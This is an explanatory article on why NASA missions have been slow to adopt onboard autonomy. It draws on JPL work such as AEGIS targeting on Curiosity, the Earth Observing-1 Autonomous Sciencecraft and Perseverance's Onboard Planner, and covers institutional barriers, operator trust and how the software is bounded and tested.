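# Why space missions adopt onboard autonomy slowly: lessons published by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory

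## Why spacecraft need onboard autonomy, and what Chien and Wagstaff argued in 2017

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in Pasadena, California, is a research and development center that the California Institute of Technology manages for NASA. It runs missions such as the Curiosity rover on Mars. Since the 1990s, its researchers have also written software that lets a spacecraft make some of its own decisions, and several of these programs have flown successfully. The latest is the Onboard Planner, which has scheduled the Perseverance rover's activities since 5 October 2023 (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*). Most missions still fly without such software, and some of the most detailed explanations of why come from JPL.

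All spacecraft rely on automation, which means carrying out instructions that people planned in advance. For an asteroid flyby, the operators (the engineers and scientists on Earth who plan a spacecraft's work and check what it did) usually estimate where the interesting features will be and send up a timed list of observations before the encounter. The spacecraft then runs the list by the clock, regardless of what its camera records.

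Onboard autonomy is software on the spacecraft that chooses how to reach goals people have set, without waiting for instructions from Earth. The Deep Impact mission needed it to hit comet Tempel 1. People chose the comet, but nobody could determine its exact size, shape and orbit from the ground, so the software had to steer the impactor into a body 7 kilometers across at 10 kilometers per second. The example comes from *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Amini, Azari and colleagues, 2020), which a mostly JPL team wrote to influence NASA's planning for the following decade.

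### The control loop through Earth

Ordinarily, a spacecraft sends data down, people use it to decide what to do, and they send new commands up. Amini and colleagues compare the time this cycle takes with how quickly something important can change in or around the spacecraft. People can make each decision themselves if the cycle is faster than the change. Otherwise, they have to predict events well enough to plan the response beforehand, and where they can't, the decision has to be made on board.

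Suppose a signal takes L minutes to travel between a spacecraft and Earth, and operators need H minutes to notice an event and prepare a response. Their command reaches the spacecraft 2L + H minutes after the event starts, so it is useful only if the event lasts longer than that. For Mars, L ranges from about 4 to about 24 minutes, according to *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time*, a post by the European Space Agency's Mars controllers.

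When Mars is at its farthest, the first sign of a 20-minute event reaches Earth 24 minutes after the event begins, four minutes after it has ended. An immediate reply would arrive at minute 48. When Mars is at its closest, the signals' round trip takes only 8 minutes, which in principle leaves 12 for people to receive the images, spot the event, agree on what to do, and write and check the commands. Curiosity's team works far more slowly than that, sending the rover a list of commands once a day based on the previous day's images.

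The speed of light sets only the minimum delay. The actual delay also depends on when an antenna is available to contact the spacecraft, how much data the link can carry, and how long people take to plan. After a drive, Curiosity may wait several hours in new surroundings for fresh instructions. One proposed Mercury lander would have to work through a night with six weeks of no contact. Asteroid flybys are difficult because they are so short. When the European probe Rosetta passed the asteroid Lutetia in 2010 at about 15 kilometers per second, the encounter took less than an hour, and a signal needed roughly an hour to reach Earth and return. Chien, Bue and colleagues (2014) point out in *Agile Science* that operators cannot use data from early in such a flyby to change what the spacecraft does later in it.

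Autonomy first took hold in guidance, control and fault protection (the software that puts a damaged or malfunctioning spacecraft into a safe state) because those jobs can't wait for commands from Earth. Radiation around Jupiter repeatedly tripped the Galileo probe's electronics, and onboard software kept the craft at a safe temperature while its operators couldn't control it.

The argument from the loop is strong, but it shows that autonomy is necessary only for things that are both fast and hard to predict. A rock on Mars will still be there tomorrow, so the case for using autonomy to study it rests on the hours a rover wastes while it waits, and a mission can decide to accept that. Amini and colleagues separate missions that autonomy makes possible from the much larger group, nearly all missions, that it would only make more productive. The gains in that larger group could still be big.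 In a JPL study called Self-Reliant Rover, operators gave a test rover on Earth the intent of a science campaign instead of a sequence of activities. The rover needed 80% fewer sols (Martian days, about 24 hours and 40 minutes) to finish, and it surveyed 267% more locations per week. A rover on Mars might not do as well, but the test gives an idea of how much time missions lose to the daily cycle.

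### The 2017 article

Steve Chien, who works on autonomous space systems at JPL, and Kiri Wagstaff, then in JPL's machine learning group, published "Robotic space exploration agents" in the journal *Science Robotics* in June 2017. This short commentary, a Focus article, mainly argues for autonomy. Other JPL papers analyze in detail why missions are slow to adopt it.

Chien and Wagstaff (2017) make both of the arguments above in their abstract. They argue that spacecraft that make some exploration decisions themselves can do traditional science more efficiently and can also make "otherwise impossible observations". For example, a spacecraft could respond to a short-lived plume at a comet millions of miles from Earth.

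Rosetta photographed such a plume on 29 July 2015 while orbiting comet 67P/Churyumov-Gerasimenko. It was the brightest jet the spacecraft had yet seen there. According to JPL's *Rosetta Comet Outburst Captured* (2015), the jet was absent from an image taken 18 minutes earlier and had largely faded in one taken 18 minutes later. Rosetta's cameras caught 34 outbursts in the three months around the comet's closest approach to the Sun, each typically in a single frame.

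These outbursts support Chien and Wagstaff's point, but only for follow-up observations. Rosetta recorded the outbursts without any onboard decision-making because its cameras were already taking pictures. However, no one on Earth could react while a jet lasted, for instance by taking images faster or pointing an instrument with a narrow field of view at it.

Chien, Wagstaff and their JPL co-authors had already built a prototype for that follow-up, which they described in *Agile Science*. The software searches each new image for features that scientists specified beforehand, such as a bright patch or a plume, and works out where each feature is on the comet or asteroid. It uses the spacecraft's path, the body's rotation and the position of the Sun to calculate when the instruments could view that place again. It adds the new observation to the existing plan if the scientists' priorities justify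 it. In 2014 the prototype ran on a workstation, and the team was still moving it to a setup closer to a flight computer.

A list of features drawn up in advance leaves out anything scientists haven't thought of. In the JPL release accompanying the 2017 article, Wagstaff worried about missing a discovery because no one had programmed the spacecraft to look for it. Her solution is to give the spacecraft a statistical model of what is normal so that it can flag whatever doesn't fit. Scientists can build this model before launch for places they already know well. In a new environment, such as the surroundings of Jupiter's moon Europa, the spacecraft would have to build the model from its own observations as it makes them.

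That second version is much harder, because something can be statistically odd without being interesting. A spacecraft that investigates every oddity will waste time on camera faults and strange shadows. The designers of the *Agile Science* prototype saw a need for safeguards even in searches for known features. One option was to respond to a plume only if it appeared in several images in a row. Raymond Francis, a JPL engineer who works on autonomous targeting, told Popular Science in *The Curiosity rover and other spacecraft are learning to think for themselves* that scientists still knew too little about what Europa's surface looks like to design vision software that would work there.

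Chien and Wagstaff both described a continuing role for people. Chien told JPL that he wanted AI to be "more like a smart assistant collaborating with the scientist", so that robots would search for features of interest while people analyzed and interpreted data. Wagstaff expected "a strong role for high-level human direction" for the foreseeable future, and both stressed that the technology had a long way to go. Popular Science quotes a passage from the article about orbiters, rovers and aircraft that might one day organize themselves to explore a distant world. It also mentions Chien's view that a robot in Europa's ocean would probably have to explore for days, weeks or months without human input. A probe at Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, would wait eight years for a reply. These arguments concern what future missions will need and don't show that the software for them exists.

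### AEGIS, the target-picking software on Curiosity

The same issue of *Science Robotics* carried much firmer evidence, though for a more modest kind of autonomy. Francis, Estlin and colleagues (2017), in *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory*, reported on software that had been choosing rocks for Curiosity since May 2016. (A science news site printed the abstract of this paper under the title of Chien and Wagstaff's article. The results belong to Francis and his co-authors.)

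ChemCam is a laser instrument on Curiosity's mast. It vaporizes a spot, usually less than a millimeter wide, on a rock up to 7 meters away, and scientists use the light from the plasma to identify what the rock is made of. To aim the laser, they need pictures of the surroundings, and just after a drive they have none. The team used to fill this gap with "blind" targeting, in which Curiosity fired the laser at a preset angle and measured whatever was there. About half the time the laser hit soil, Francis said in JPL's *Laser-targeting A.I. Yields More Mars Science* (2017).

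AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) lets the rover choose a target instead of pointing at a preset angle. *Automating Science on Mars* (Francis and Estlin, 2018) explains how it works. The rover takes a picture with its navigation camera. The software finds sharp edges in the picture and joins them into closed outlines, most of which are rocks or exposed bedrock. It calculates properties such as brightness, shape and distance for each outline. It discards targets that are too small or out of range, and ranks the rest by how closely they match the scientists' description of an ideal target. Then it points ChemCam at the top-ranked target and fires, without anyone on Earth approving that target.

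Scientists influence the choice of targets beforehand by writing what the team calls a scene profile, which contains the settings for taking the image and for finding, filtering and ranking targets. They can write one profile for pale bedrock and another for dark loose stones, and switch between them as the terrain changes. Operators decide whether to run AEGIS, and they leave it off when the batteries are low or the rover already has too much data to send home. AEGIS can't select a target on or near the rover, because the laser could damage the rover, or one too close to the Sun in the sky, because sunlight through ChemCam's telescope could ruin the instrument.

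AEGIS also has the smaller job of correcting the laser's aim. Some mineral veins on Mars are less than 5 millimeters wide, and when operators aim the laser from Earth, it can be off by a few milliradians. An error of 2 milliradians at a distance of 3 meters shifts the laser spot by 6 millimeters (0.002 × 3 meters), enough to miss such a vein. AEGIS lets the rover take a close-up image, find the vein and adjust its aim. Operators used this mode only twice in the first year.

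Francis and colleagues' main result was that AEGIS picked outcrop (exposed bedrock), the material the scientists most wanted, more than 93% of the time. Without intelligent targeting, they would have expected about 24%. The result covers the last 2.5 kilometers of driving they analyzed, all of it into terrain the rover had not visited before.

The 93% measures how well AEGIS followed a request. Popular Science wrongly reported it as a measure of whether AEGIS chose the rock a geologist would have chosen, but two people who both want bedrock can easily disagree about which piece. The 24% is easy to beat, since it represents firing the laser without looking. It is still a fair comparison, because no geologist had seen the site in the hours after a drive, and the realistic alternatives to AEGIS were a blind shot or no shot.

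The team's use of the software, AEGIS, is at least as persuasive as the percentage. In the first year they used it 54 times, on almost every drive when there was power to spare. By March 2018 it had measured more than 130 targets that, according to Francis and Estlin, ChemCam would otherwise not have observed. Some measurements reached Earth in time to shape the next day's plan, including readings of unusual amounts of chlorine and, on a separate occasion, silica in nearby rocks. When a site had three types of rock and AEGIS had already sampled one, the scientists could spend their time on the other two.

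### Success without wide adoption

AEGIS was first used on the Opportunity rover, then on Curiosity and later on Perseverance. Earlier JPL software also had good results. The Remote Agent controlled the Deep Space One probe for 48 hours in 1999, and the Autonomous Sciencecraft ran on the Earth Observing-1 satellite from 2003 to 2017.

Most missions did not copy these examples. Chien (2025) wrote in *AI for Science (Space)*, a set of symposium slides, that space missions had used AI for decades but had realized only "a small proportion of its potential impact". Even AI scheduling, which mostly runs on computers on the ground and so risks far less, had reached "a tiny fraction" of the missions that could use it. Amini and colleagues had found the same in 2020 for onboard functions that had already flown and that offered a lot of value for little risk. These functions were "not regularly used",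 either on NASA's largest missions or on the ones that teams compete to fly. The paper, whose endorsers included Chien, attributed this to barriers within NASA's institutions.

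## Why successful demonstrations did not become standard practice

In 1998, NASA launched Deep Space One, the probe that would test the Remote Agent. Frost (2011), of NASA's Ames Research Center, recalled in *Challenges and Opportunities for Autonomous Systems in Space* that specialists at the time expected most spacecraft to carry similar software before long. This did not happen. Amini and colleagues blame how NASA matures technology and selects missions, as well as poor coordination between its directorates (the agency's main divisions).

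### Readiness levels, flight heritage and divided budgets

NASA rates a technology's maturity on a nine-step scale, the technology readiness level (TRL). The scale suits a new detector well because engineers know what the detector has to do and what it will connect to, and they can reproduce its working conditions in a laboratory. A modest grant can move it up a step. A planner that schedules a whole spacecraft's work, by contrast, has to account for power, temperature, data storage and pointing all at once, so adopting it changes the spacecraft's design, the tests, the ground software and people's jobs. Amini and colleagues argue that NASA can't achieve this kind of autonomy through a series of small investments in separate functions.

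That explains why NASA has little autonomy that coordinates a whole spacecraft, but competition between missions better explains why they also pass over self-contained functions that have already flown, such as the software that steered Deep Impact's impactor. Teams propose missions under a cost cap, and reviewers treat flight heritage (a record of earlier successful use in space) as evidence of low risk. Software that has flown once or twice has less heritage than planning on the ground, which has been used for decades. Even for Dragonfly, a rotorcraft that NASA plans to fly on Saturn's moon Titan, opportunistic science is not part of the basic mission, according to Amini and colleagues.

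Low demand for autonomy is also partly self-perpetuating. Three JPL engineers, Nesnas, Fesq and Volpe, point out in their 2021 review *Autonomy for Space Robots* that teams usually design missions around current practice. Few of the resulting designs need autonomy, so mission teams seldom request it.

The directorates for science, space technology and human exploration could share the cost of developing autonomy, but none has a direct incentive to plan for the whole agency. Amini and colleagues say this leads to duplicated work and software that rarely flies again. NASA once had a program to test new technology in flight, the New Millennium Program, which launched Deep Space One and Earth Observing-1. By 2011, Frost found no long-term strategy for continuing that work on autonomy.

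These complaints date back at least to 1980, when a NASA study group published its final report, *Machine Intelligence and Robotics*. The group had begun examining the agency's use of machine intelligence in 1977. The astronomer Carl Sagan chaired it, and its members included computer scientists such as Marvin Minsky. Amini and colleagues quote the report's description of NASA's use of computer science as "conservative and unimaginative". According to a summary in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the group judged NASA to be 5 to 15 years behind the leading edge in computing.

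NASA's *Machine Intelligence and Robotics* (1979), an executive summary, explains how missions can end up flying obsolete computers. For any one mission, the safest choice is a computer system that has already worked on an earlier mission. Because most missions take five to ten years to prepare, repeating that choice can keep an obsolete system in use for a decade or more. The same thing happened with vidicons, a type of television camera tube that NASA relied on for 15 years of lunar and planetary exploration. NASA was using up a stockpile of them after manufacturers had stopped making them.

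The same complaint recurred after 40 years, which suggests that the incentives have lasted. But many of the people who complained both times worked on this kind of software and wanted NASA to invest more in it. The Sagan group also conceded that the problem existed across the government and that NASA was probably one of the less resistant agencies.

Most of Amini and colleagues' recommendations would change what a team gains or loses by choosing autonomy. They want NASA to give competing teams a cost incentive to use autonomy, and to demonstrate autonomous functions on missions extended past their original end date. The directorates would jointly fund places to test the software, possibly including small satellites. Reviewers would consider the risk of leaving new technology out of a mission, and would use other measures of maturity alongside the TRL scale. NASA would also set a date after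 which it would expect new missions to send goals instead of timed lists of commands.

The most doubtful proposal is to set a series of deadlines for putting increasing amounts of autonomy on all planetary science missions. This would build experience, but some missions would carry software they had little use for.

### When caution is reasonable

Nesnas and colleagues say that missions adopt autonomy only when they can't meet their objectives without it, as in landing on Mars. They call this attitude understandable, because missions are expensive and chances to visit other worlds are rare. Engineers also can't travel to Saturn to repair a probe.

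Skeptics of onboard autonomy point out that Cassini achieved great success at Saturn with people making the decisions. The ground has a wide range of experts and far more computing power than a spacecraft, and a delay of a few hours is often tolerable. Nesnas and colleagues acknowledge these arguments but reply that relying on the ground only works if operators can roughly predict what will happen and the spacecraft has enough power, time and communication to wait for their decisions.

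Both conditions usually hold for an orbiter. Well-understood physics determines its path, and Galileo and Cassini could carry out prepared commands for up to 14 days unattended. The conditions would not hold for a Europa lander, which would have a short life on a surface that nobody has seen in detail. When Nesnas and colleagues wrote, each pixel in the best images of Europa covered 6 meters, too coarse to show the ground under a lander. So the caution that makes sense for many of the missions NASA has flown makes much less sense for some of those it wants to fly next.

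Frost writes that NASA treats failure as embarrassing even on missions where it explicitly accepted more risk to save money or time. If NASA counted only the science, it would accept up to about a 9% added chance of losing the spacecraft at the start in exchange for a 10% higher return from autonomy, since 1.10 × 0.91 is roughly 1. The added chance of loss would also be hard to know in advance, which is one reason testing matters so much.

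Autonomy can also make a mission safer. Dawn, a probe with a low-thrust electric engine, once lost four days of thrust, which delayed its first planned orbit around the dwarf planet Ceres by 26 days. Amini and colleagues argue that software able to restore a spacecraft to working order would limit such delays. A mission team comparing designs therefore has to weigh the risk of autonomy against the more familiar risk of waiting for operators.

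### Would it save money?

Amini and colleagues also make a financial case. They report that NASA's science directorate had spent $2.4 billion, in 2020 dollars, on mission operations over ten years. They write that running the missions 20% more efficiently could have made $480 million available to NASA.

The multiplication is correct, but the 20% is an assumption. The paper itself calls for NASA to commission an independent study, perhaps from the National Academy of Sciences, of how far autonomy could cut operations costs and how much it would take to achieve those cuts.

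The $480 million also excludes what a mission must spend to adapt the software, test it and train people to use it. If operations cost C dollars a year, autonomy saves a fraction s of that for n years, and this extra preparation costs K dollars, the mission saves money only if s × C × n is greater than K.

A hypothetical mission that spends $15 million a year on operations for four years would save $12 million if autonomy cut those costs by 20%. Autonomy would lose money if the preparation cost more than that. If five such missions used the same software, they would save $60 million in total, and NASA would pay for much of the development only once. The financial case therefore depends heavily on reuse, which NASA's divided directorates make difficult.

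Nesnas and colleagues also expect operations to cost more at first with autonomy and to become cheaper once it is standard practice, so the first mission to adopt it benefits least. Frost writes that the benefits are often much harder to quantify than the costs, which puts autonomy at a disadvantage when a team has to defend its budget.

People in industry also disagree about whether autonomy is worth its cost. For *Robot, Take the Joystick*, Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five space robotics professionals from five companies in November 2023. One described autonomy as "spending $100 to save a nickel" and thought very expensive missions were under pressure to include as little of it as possible. Another, who spoke about robots that service satellites, expected autonomy built now to "pay off heavily in spades later". They could both be right, since the first was thinking of very costly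 missions and the second of technology that a company would reuse. Some of the five said autonomy wasn't worth developing for a single use.

Past forecasts are a reason to be wary of large projected savings. The Sagan group cited a JPL estimate that machine intelligence could save NASA $1.5 billion a year by 2000, and warned that the true figure might be several times higher or lower. The group also projected that the cost of a typical mission operation would fall by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Amini and colleagues admit that the fully autonomous mission control behind such forecasts never arrived, but maintain that experience supports the prediction. Their example is Earth Observing-1, which saved significant mission time by discarding cloudy images, but that saving was nowhere near hundredfold. Even a hundredfold drop in the cost of one operation wouldn't shrink the budget if spacecraft then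 performed a hundred times as many operations.

### What operators lose when a planner takes over

Adopting a planner also requires training, because it changes how operators check whether their spacecraft is healthy. With a timed list of commands, they can usually make one prediction of what the spacecraft will do and how its battery, temperatures and data storage will change. They then compare that prediction with the telemetry, the measurements the spacecraft sends home. If the two match, they can be fairly confident that the spacecraft is healthy.

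That check stops working once the spacecraft makes its own schedule. Castano, Rossi and colleagues explain in *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* (2023) that a small change in the spacecraft or its surroundings can make a planner produce a very different schedule that still does what the operators wanted. For instance, if a camera restarts and an observation runs long, the planner might drop a less important target. The telemetry would then differ from the most likely prediction even though the planner had worked correctly.

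The opposite case is more worrying. If a battery holds less charge than it should, a good planner reschedules the tasks that use the most power and may still complete all the goals, so operators who check only the goals could miss the failing battery. Such faults become harder to detect from the results as planners get better at working around them.

Sending home the full reasoning behind each decision would help, but the missions that most need autonomy can often transmit the least data. *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, an earlier paper by Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, describes a probe that looks for plumes on Neptune's moon Triton and reports none. There might have been no plumes, or the detection threshold might have been too high, or the camera badly adjusted. The probe can't send back every image for people to check. Frost says that short periods of autonomy may even be worse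 than none, because people who have to step in will spend a long time working out what state the spacecraft is in and how it got there.

Castano and colleagues, who work mostly at JPL, addressed this by designing a way to operate a hypothetical mission to Neptune and its moon Triton. Scientists first list their goals by priority and set conditions for them, such as photographing a plume only if it is still active. They also define how to measure progress, for example by setting a target of ten plumes. They can ask for more than the spacecraft has time or power to do, because the planner will drop the lowest-priority goals.

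Next, the team describes what might vary, including how long tasks take, how much power they use, how long plumes last and how likely a camera is to fail. Software picks a random value for each, runs a simulated spacecraft with a copy of the onboard planner, and records what happens. It repeats this many times and groups similar results to show which combinations of observations are likely and which are rare. If some results come too close to a power limit or miss something important, the team adjusts the goals and simulates again before sending them to the spacecraft.

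When data comes back, operators select the simulations closest to what the spacecraft did. They compare the real battery level with the levels in those simulations rather than with a single forecast. A level lower than in any of them would deserve a closer look even if the spacecraft met every goal. Other software estimates values the spacecraft did not send and compares possible explanations, such as a missing plume and a badly set detector. The last task is to explain each decision in terms of the goals, the spacecraft's state and what it had detected.

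Castano and colleagues also concluded from early user studies that teams need a new specialist, an autonomy engineer, who understands both the planner and traditional operations and can translate between them.

The method gives operators back a basis for comparison, but it is only as good as the simulations. If the team leaves a type of failure out of its models, none of the simulated runs will show it. Operators may notice that something doesn't match the simulations, but they will have to work out the cause themselves.

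### Six people and 10,000 simulated outcomes

Castano and colleagues tried an early version over three days with six participants, two from the research team and four who worked on JPL flight projects. The tools were click-through prototypes, meaning screens without the full software behind them, and a facilitator operated them at the participants' request.

The participants learned that the spacecraft had found an unexpected plume on Triton. They had to plan another look without knowing whether the plume would still be there, and the new observation conflicted with the existing plan. In the next part of the exercise, the spacecraft found the plume again and photographed it. The researchers then introduced a camera restart to see whether the operators would still trust the spacecraft. Because of the restart, it captured only the lower-priority feature from the existing plan.

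The participants generally completed their tasks, and the most useful findings concern how they negotiated. They made their first choices from rough estimates, and only then saw detailed predictions based on 10,000 simulated outcomes. These predictions showed a 2% chance of making all three of the observations they had been arguing about. One scientist pointed out that a team could spend a month arguing over which to give up before learning that it might get them all. Castano and colleagues concluded that they should run more of the simulations earlier.

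After another scientist agreed to make room for a new observation, the chance of getting their own observation fell from almost 100% to 70%. The scientist felt that the change had put their observation at risk. The group discussed ways to compromise, including relaxing the plan without using autonomy.

Suppose adding a new observation lowers an existing one's chance of success by 30 percentage points. If the new observation has probability p of succeeding, adding it raises the expected scientific value only if p times its value exceeds 0.3 times the value of the existing one. Simulations can estimate the probabilities but not how much each observation is worth, and the person whose observation becomes less likely to succeed may not be the one who benefits. A team on a conventional mission argues about which observations to include, but then knows what it has included. With onboard autonomy,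 the autonomy engineer in the study said, "we're never really sure what's in and out".

The percentages are also less certain than the 10,000 outcomes make them look. In that many independent runs, a 2% result would appear about 200 times, with a standard error from random sampling of only about 0.14 percentage points. But a small sampling error doesn't make the percentages accurate if the assumptions about Triton are wrong. Some of the scientists raised this concern, noting that the models described places people know very little about.

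The study revealed confusing screens and disputes that the designers did not foresee, but it was too small to show how often operators would overlook a failing part, or whether they would do better with these tools than with their current ones. The autonomy engineer, whose role is central to the design, was one of the two participants from the research team. By 2023, Castano and colleagues reported that a multi-day simulation covering several flybys had "largely validated" the approach, but that simulation also used mockups.

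A 2023 paper calls users' lack of trust in autonomy one of the most significant barriers to adopting it. Nesnas and colleagues mention fears of losing jobs and control. Smith and colleagues interviewed professionals who saw similar resistance outside JPL. One said that people in the industry were "used to humans in the loop" and would want to be able to take back control even where this did not improve safety. That person's company let people abort its system's operations to increase trust, although an abort at the wrong moment could increase the danger.

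But the same interviews also contain worries about too much trust. One participant thought many people in the space community had "a false sense of security" about autonomy, and some trusted the software more than they trusted a human operator under pressure. Five interviews are too few to show how common these views are. Most of the five participants were managers or executives, and only one had worked as a spacecraft operator, so much of what they said about operators' attitudes was secondhand.

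## How JPL limits and tests onboard software before giving it authority

Operators' trust in a planner should depend on how much its developers could check beforehand. Engineers call this checking verification (confirming that the software meets its specification) and validation (confirming that it does what the mission needs). A team can rehearse a timed list of commands, but a planner's schedule depends on conditions such as the battery level and whether the last activity finished, so each revision can lead to a different sequence of activities.

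Perseverance's planner revises its schedule about 16 times a sol. If each revision had only two possible outcomes, one sol could unfold in 2^16, or 65,536, ways, and a three-sol plan in about 280 trillion.

In *Validating the Autonomous Science Agent*, Chien, Cichy and colleagues did a similar count for the Autonomous Sciencecraft on the Earth Observing-1 satellite. They described each test with 22 parameters for the state of the spacecraft and 16 for the observations scientists wanted. Even if each parameter had only two values, normal and failed, there would be 2^38 combinations, about 270 billion. The team expected to have time for about 2,400 two-hour runs, enough to test one combination in every 115 million.

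The team therefore planned to choose the runs systematically. They gave each parameter five values, from unusually low to unusually high. Changing one parameter at a time takes about 150 runs. There are 17,575 ways to pair a value of one parameter with a value of another, but each run sets all 38 parameters and so covers 703 of these pairs. Fewer than 100 well-chosen runs can cover them all. These runs can still miss a fault that appears only with a particular combination of three values, so the team also planned runs with random values and with sudden changes partway through.

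Since no test campaign can cover every situation, JPL has relied on bounded autonomy, in which the software makes only certain decisions, within limits that people or simpler software enforce.

### Two early experiments

The developers of the Remote Agent originally meant it to control Deep Space One for the whole mission. According to Freed, Bonasso and colleagues in *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems*, the mission reduced this to partial control during a two-week period when nothing critical was happening.

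The software failed in flight when its executive, the component that carried out the plan, deadlocked. In a deadlock, parts of a program stop because each is waiting for another. Errors like this depend on the exact timing of events inside the computer, so a program can pass the same test many times and then freeze.

Model checking is better than testing at finding timing errors. A tool works through the possible orders of events in a model of the program, including orders that would rarely come up in a test. Freed's *Trusted Autonomy for Space Flight Systems*, an earlier draft of the same paper, reports that researchers had tried this on one part of the executive and found five timing errors that extensive testing had missed. The same type of error in a different part of the software caused the deadlock. A later study concluded that more automated tools would have made model checking less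 work and would very likely have caught the error before flight.

JPL tried the Autonomous Sciencecraft software on Earth Observing-1 only after the satellite had finished its main mission, when a failure would do less harm. Several layers of software also protected the satellite. At the top, a planner called CASPER scheduled observations and downlinks several orbits ahead. Below it, an executive called SCL turned these activities into detailed commands and checked them against the satellite's current state. At the bottom, the satellite's original flight software rejected dangerous commands from any source and could put the satellite into a safe state.

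One risk was that Hyperion, an instrument that takes images in many wavelengths, would overheat if it stayed on for more than 19 minutes. CASPER's model paired each command to switch it on with one to switch it off in time. SCL separately tracked how long the instrument had been on and would switch it off if necessary. Operators could also disable all commands from the autonomy software. Chien and colleagues wanted these extra checks because they did not consider the satellite's own fault protection foolproof.

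The layers were not fully independent, because the team generated some of SCL's checks automatically from CASPER's model. These checks could catch a change in the satellite's state after CASPER made its plan, but not a mistake in the model. In the paper's example, the text and code comments say that Hyperion's cover must be open during a calibration, but the model and the check generated from it both require the cover to be closed. If the model was wrong, the check would have repeated its error. To find mistakes in the model, the team compared its commands with those operators had sent for past observations, and asked experts on each part of the satellite to review it.

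The team planned to hand over control gradually. SCL would first run on the satellite, but its commands would be blocked and sent to Earth for inspection. Next, CASPER and SCL would produce commands on the ground for operators to send up. Then both programs would run on board in "shadow" mode, again unable to command anything. The programs would take control only after the team had checked their shadow-mode commands.

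### What people decide and what the Onboard Planner decides

Perseverance was a harder case than Earth Observing-1 because it is more complex and valuable, and conditions on the surface of Mars vary more than conditions in orbit. But there was also more to gain from autonomy. Under the old method, operators fixed the time of every activity, nap and heating period in advance. To avoid draining the battery, they made cautious predictions of how long everything would take and how much energy it would use. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) reports that on Curiosity, which is operated the same way, activities came in 28% below such predictions on average.

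With the Onboard Planner, operators send up to 100 activities in order of priority. They set when each activity may run and any conditions it depends on, such as a drive having to finish before photography starts. They can also set limits on battery charge and peak power.

Within those limits, the planner chooses when activities start, when the rover sleeps and when to heat its motors and instruments. It leaves out an activity that doesn't fit. It can't add goals of its own or choose the route of a drive. (Routes come from other sources, which now include a vision-capable AI, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).)

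The planner makes a new schedule when a plan begins, when the rover wakes up, and when an activity fails or ends well before or after its scheduled time. It also makes one every hour while the rover is awake. In between, a simpler program called the plan controller checks once a second whether it can start the next activity early or needs to delay it.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Operators allow 60 minutes for a drive that starts at 10:00. Then they want 20 minutes of photographs, which may start any time from 10:30 to 12:00 once the drive has finished. After that the rover can sleep. The drive ends early, at 10:40.

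Under the old method, the rover stays awake but idle until 11:00, takes the photographs, and goes to sleep at 11:20. The Onboard Planner moves the photographs earlier. If rescheduling takes a minute, they run from 10:41 to 11:01 and the rover goes to sleep 19 minutes sooner. If the rover uses 60 watts more awake than asleep, this saves 19 watt-hours.

If the drive had failed, the planner would have dropped any photographs that the operators had made conditional on its success, but kept those that only required the drive to be over. Parjan and Gaines tested longer chains of dependent activities. In one test, they made an activity fail, and the planner dropped another that depended on its success. The activities after that still ran in the right order, because each required the one before it to have either finished or not been scheduled.

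### Designing software that people can check

Perseverance's onboard scheduler takes activities in order of priority, finds each one a place in the schedule that satisfies the constraints, and doesn't go back to move it. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) calls this a "priority-first non backtracking scheduler".

If there are ten activities with ten possible start times each, a single pass considers at most 100 placements, while a search through every combination could consider ten billion. The main reason for the single pass was speed, since the rover's 133-megahertz processor also has to run many other critical programs. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Reich and Chien, 2025) gives an estimated limit of 60 seconds for each scheduling run. The single pass also makes the software's behavior easier to analyze and predict.

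The scheduler misses some good schedules. For example, the top-priority activity might take an hour and be allowed to run at any time between 10:00 and 12:00, while the next takes half an hour and has to start at 10:00. If the scheduler places the first activity at 10:00, it will drop the second, although both would fit if the first started at 10:30. Operators know the order in which the scheduler works through activities, so they can avoid this by changing the priorities or the permitted times.

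Heating was a subtler problem. A motor has to reach a safe temperature before the rover uses it, and the time this takes depends on how cold the motor is when heating begins, which varies with the time of day. If heating that starts at time s takes h(s) minutes, then for an activity at time t the planner has to find an s for which s + h(s) = t. An early design used a root-finding routine, which solves the equation by repeated guesses, but it can be hard to guarantee how many guesses it will need.

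The team replaced the routine with a lookup table. Chien (2025) explains in *Trusted AI on Mars* that a lookup always finishes and always takes the same time. The team could then prove that the whole scheduler finishes by showing that each part does a limited amount of work for a given input. They also derived a formula in which the work grows at most with the cube of the number of activities, so doubling the activities could multiply the work by up to eight. The proof guarantees that the scheduler will finish, but it could still produce a bad schedule if, for example, the table of heating times is wrong.

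The team gave up some performance to make testing easier. Because scheduling takes time, an activity's start time could pass before the new schedule is ready. The planner therefore sets aside a short period, the commit window, in which a new schedule can't start anything. JPL researchers built a model that predicted how long each scheduling run would take, which would have let the planner shorten the window when a run was likely to be quick. The team decided that the gain didn't justify the extra code and testing, so the window has a fixed length. When a scheduling run finishes sooner than expected, the plan controller recovers some of the lost time by starting activities early.

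The design also helps operators understand why the rover chose a particular schedule. The rover sends home a summary of each schedule and the conditions the scheduler started from. Engineers can run the same scheduling code on Earth from those conditions and follow each step, so the rover does not have to transmit a full record of how it made the schedule.

### From simulation to Mars

Development began in 2016, more than four years before Perseverance landed, but the test campaign started only in October 2021, eight months after the landing. The delay proved useful because by 2022, when most of the testing took place, the team could use real plans and measurements from hundreds of sols.

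Earlier missions, including Earth Observing-1, had mostly tested their planners by running whole scenarios under varied conditions. Reich and Chien write that this would not have been enough for Perseverance. Their colleagues mainly tested one capability at a time, such as heating or waking up, and used whole scenarios as a secondary check. For the first release, they ran 32 groups of tests covering 154 requirements.

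The team ran most tests in a simulation several times faster than real time. When a test needed more realistic timing or heating, they used a testbed with real rover computers. They tried complete activities, such as driving, on a nearly identical rover on Earth.

The test campaign uncovered 57 anomalies, or unexpected behaviors. Engineers fixed some in the software and handled others with workarounds, such as a new rule for operators. Several critical anomalies involved heating, which is especially complicated when it continues while the rover's main computer is asleep. Finding this many anomalies shows that the tests were demanding, but not how many problems remained.

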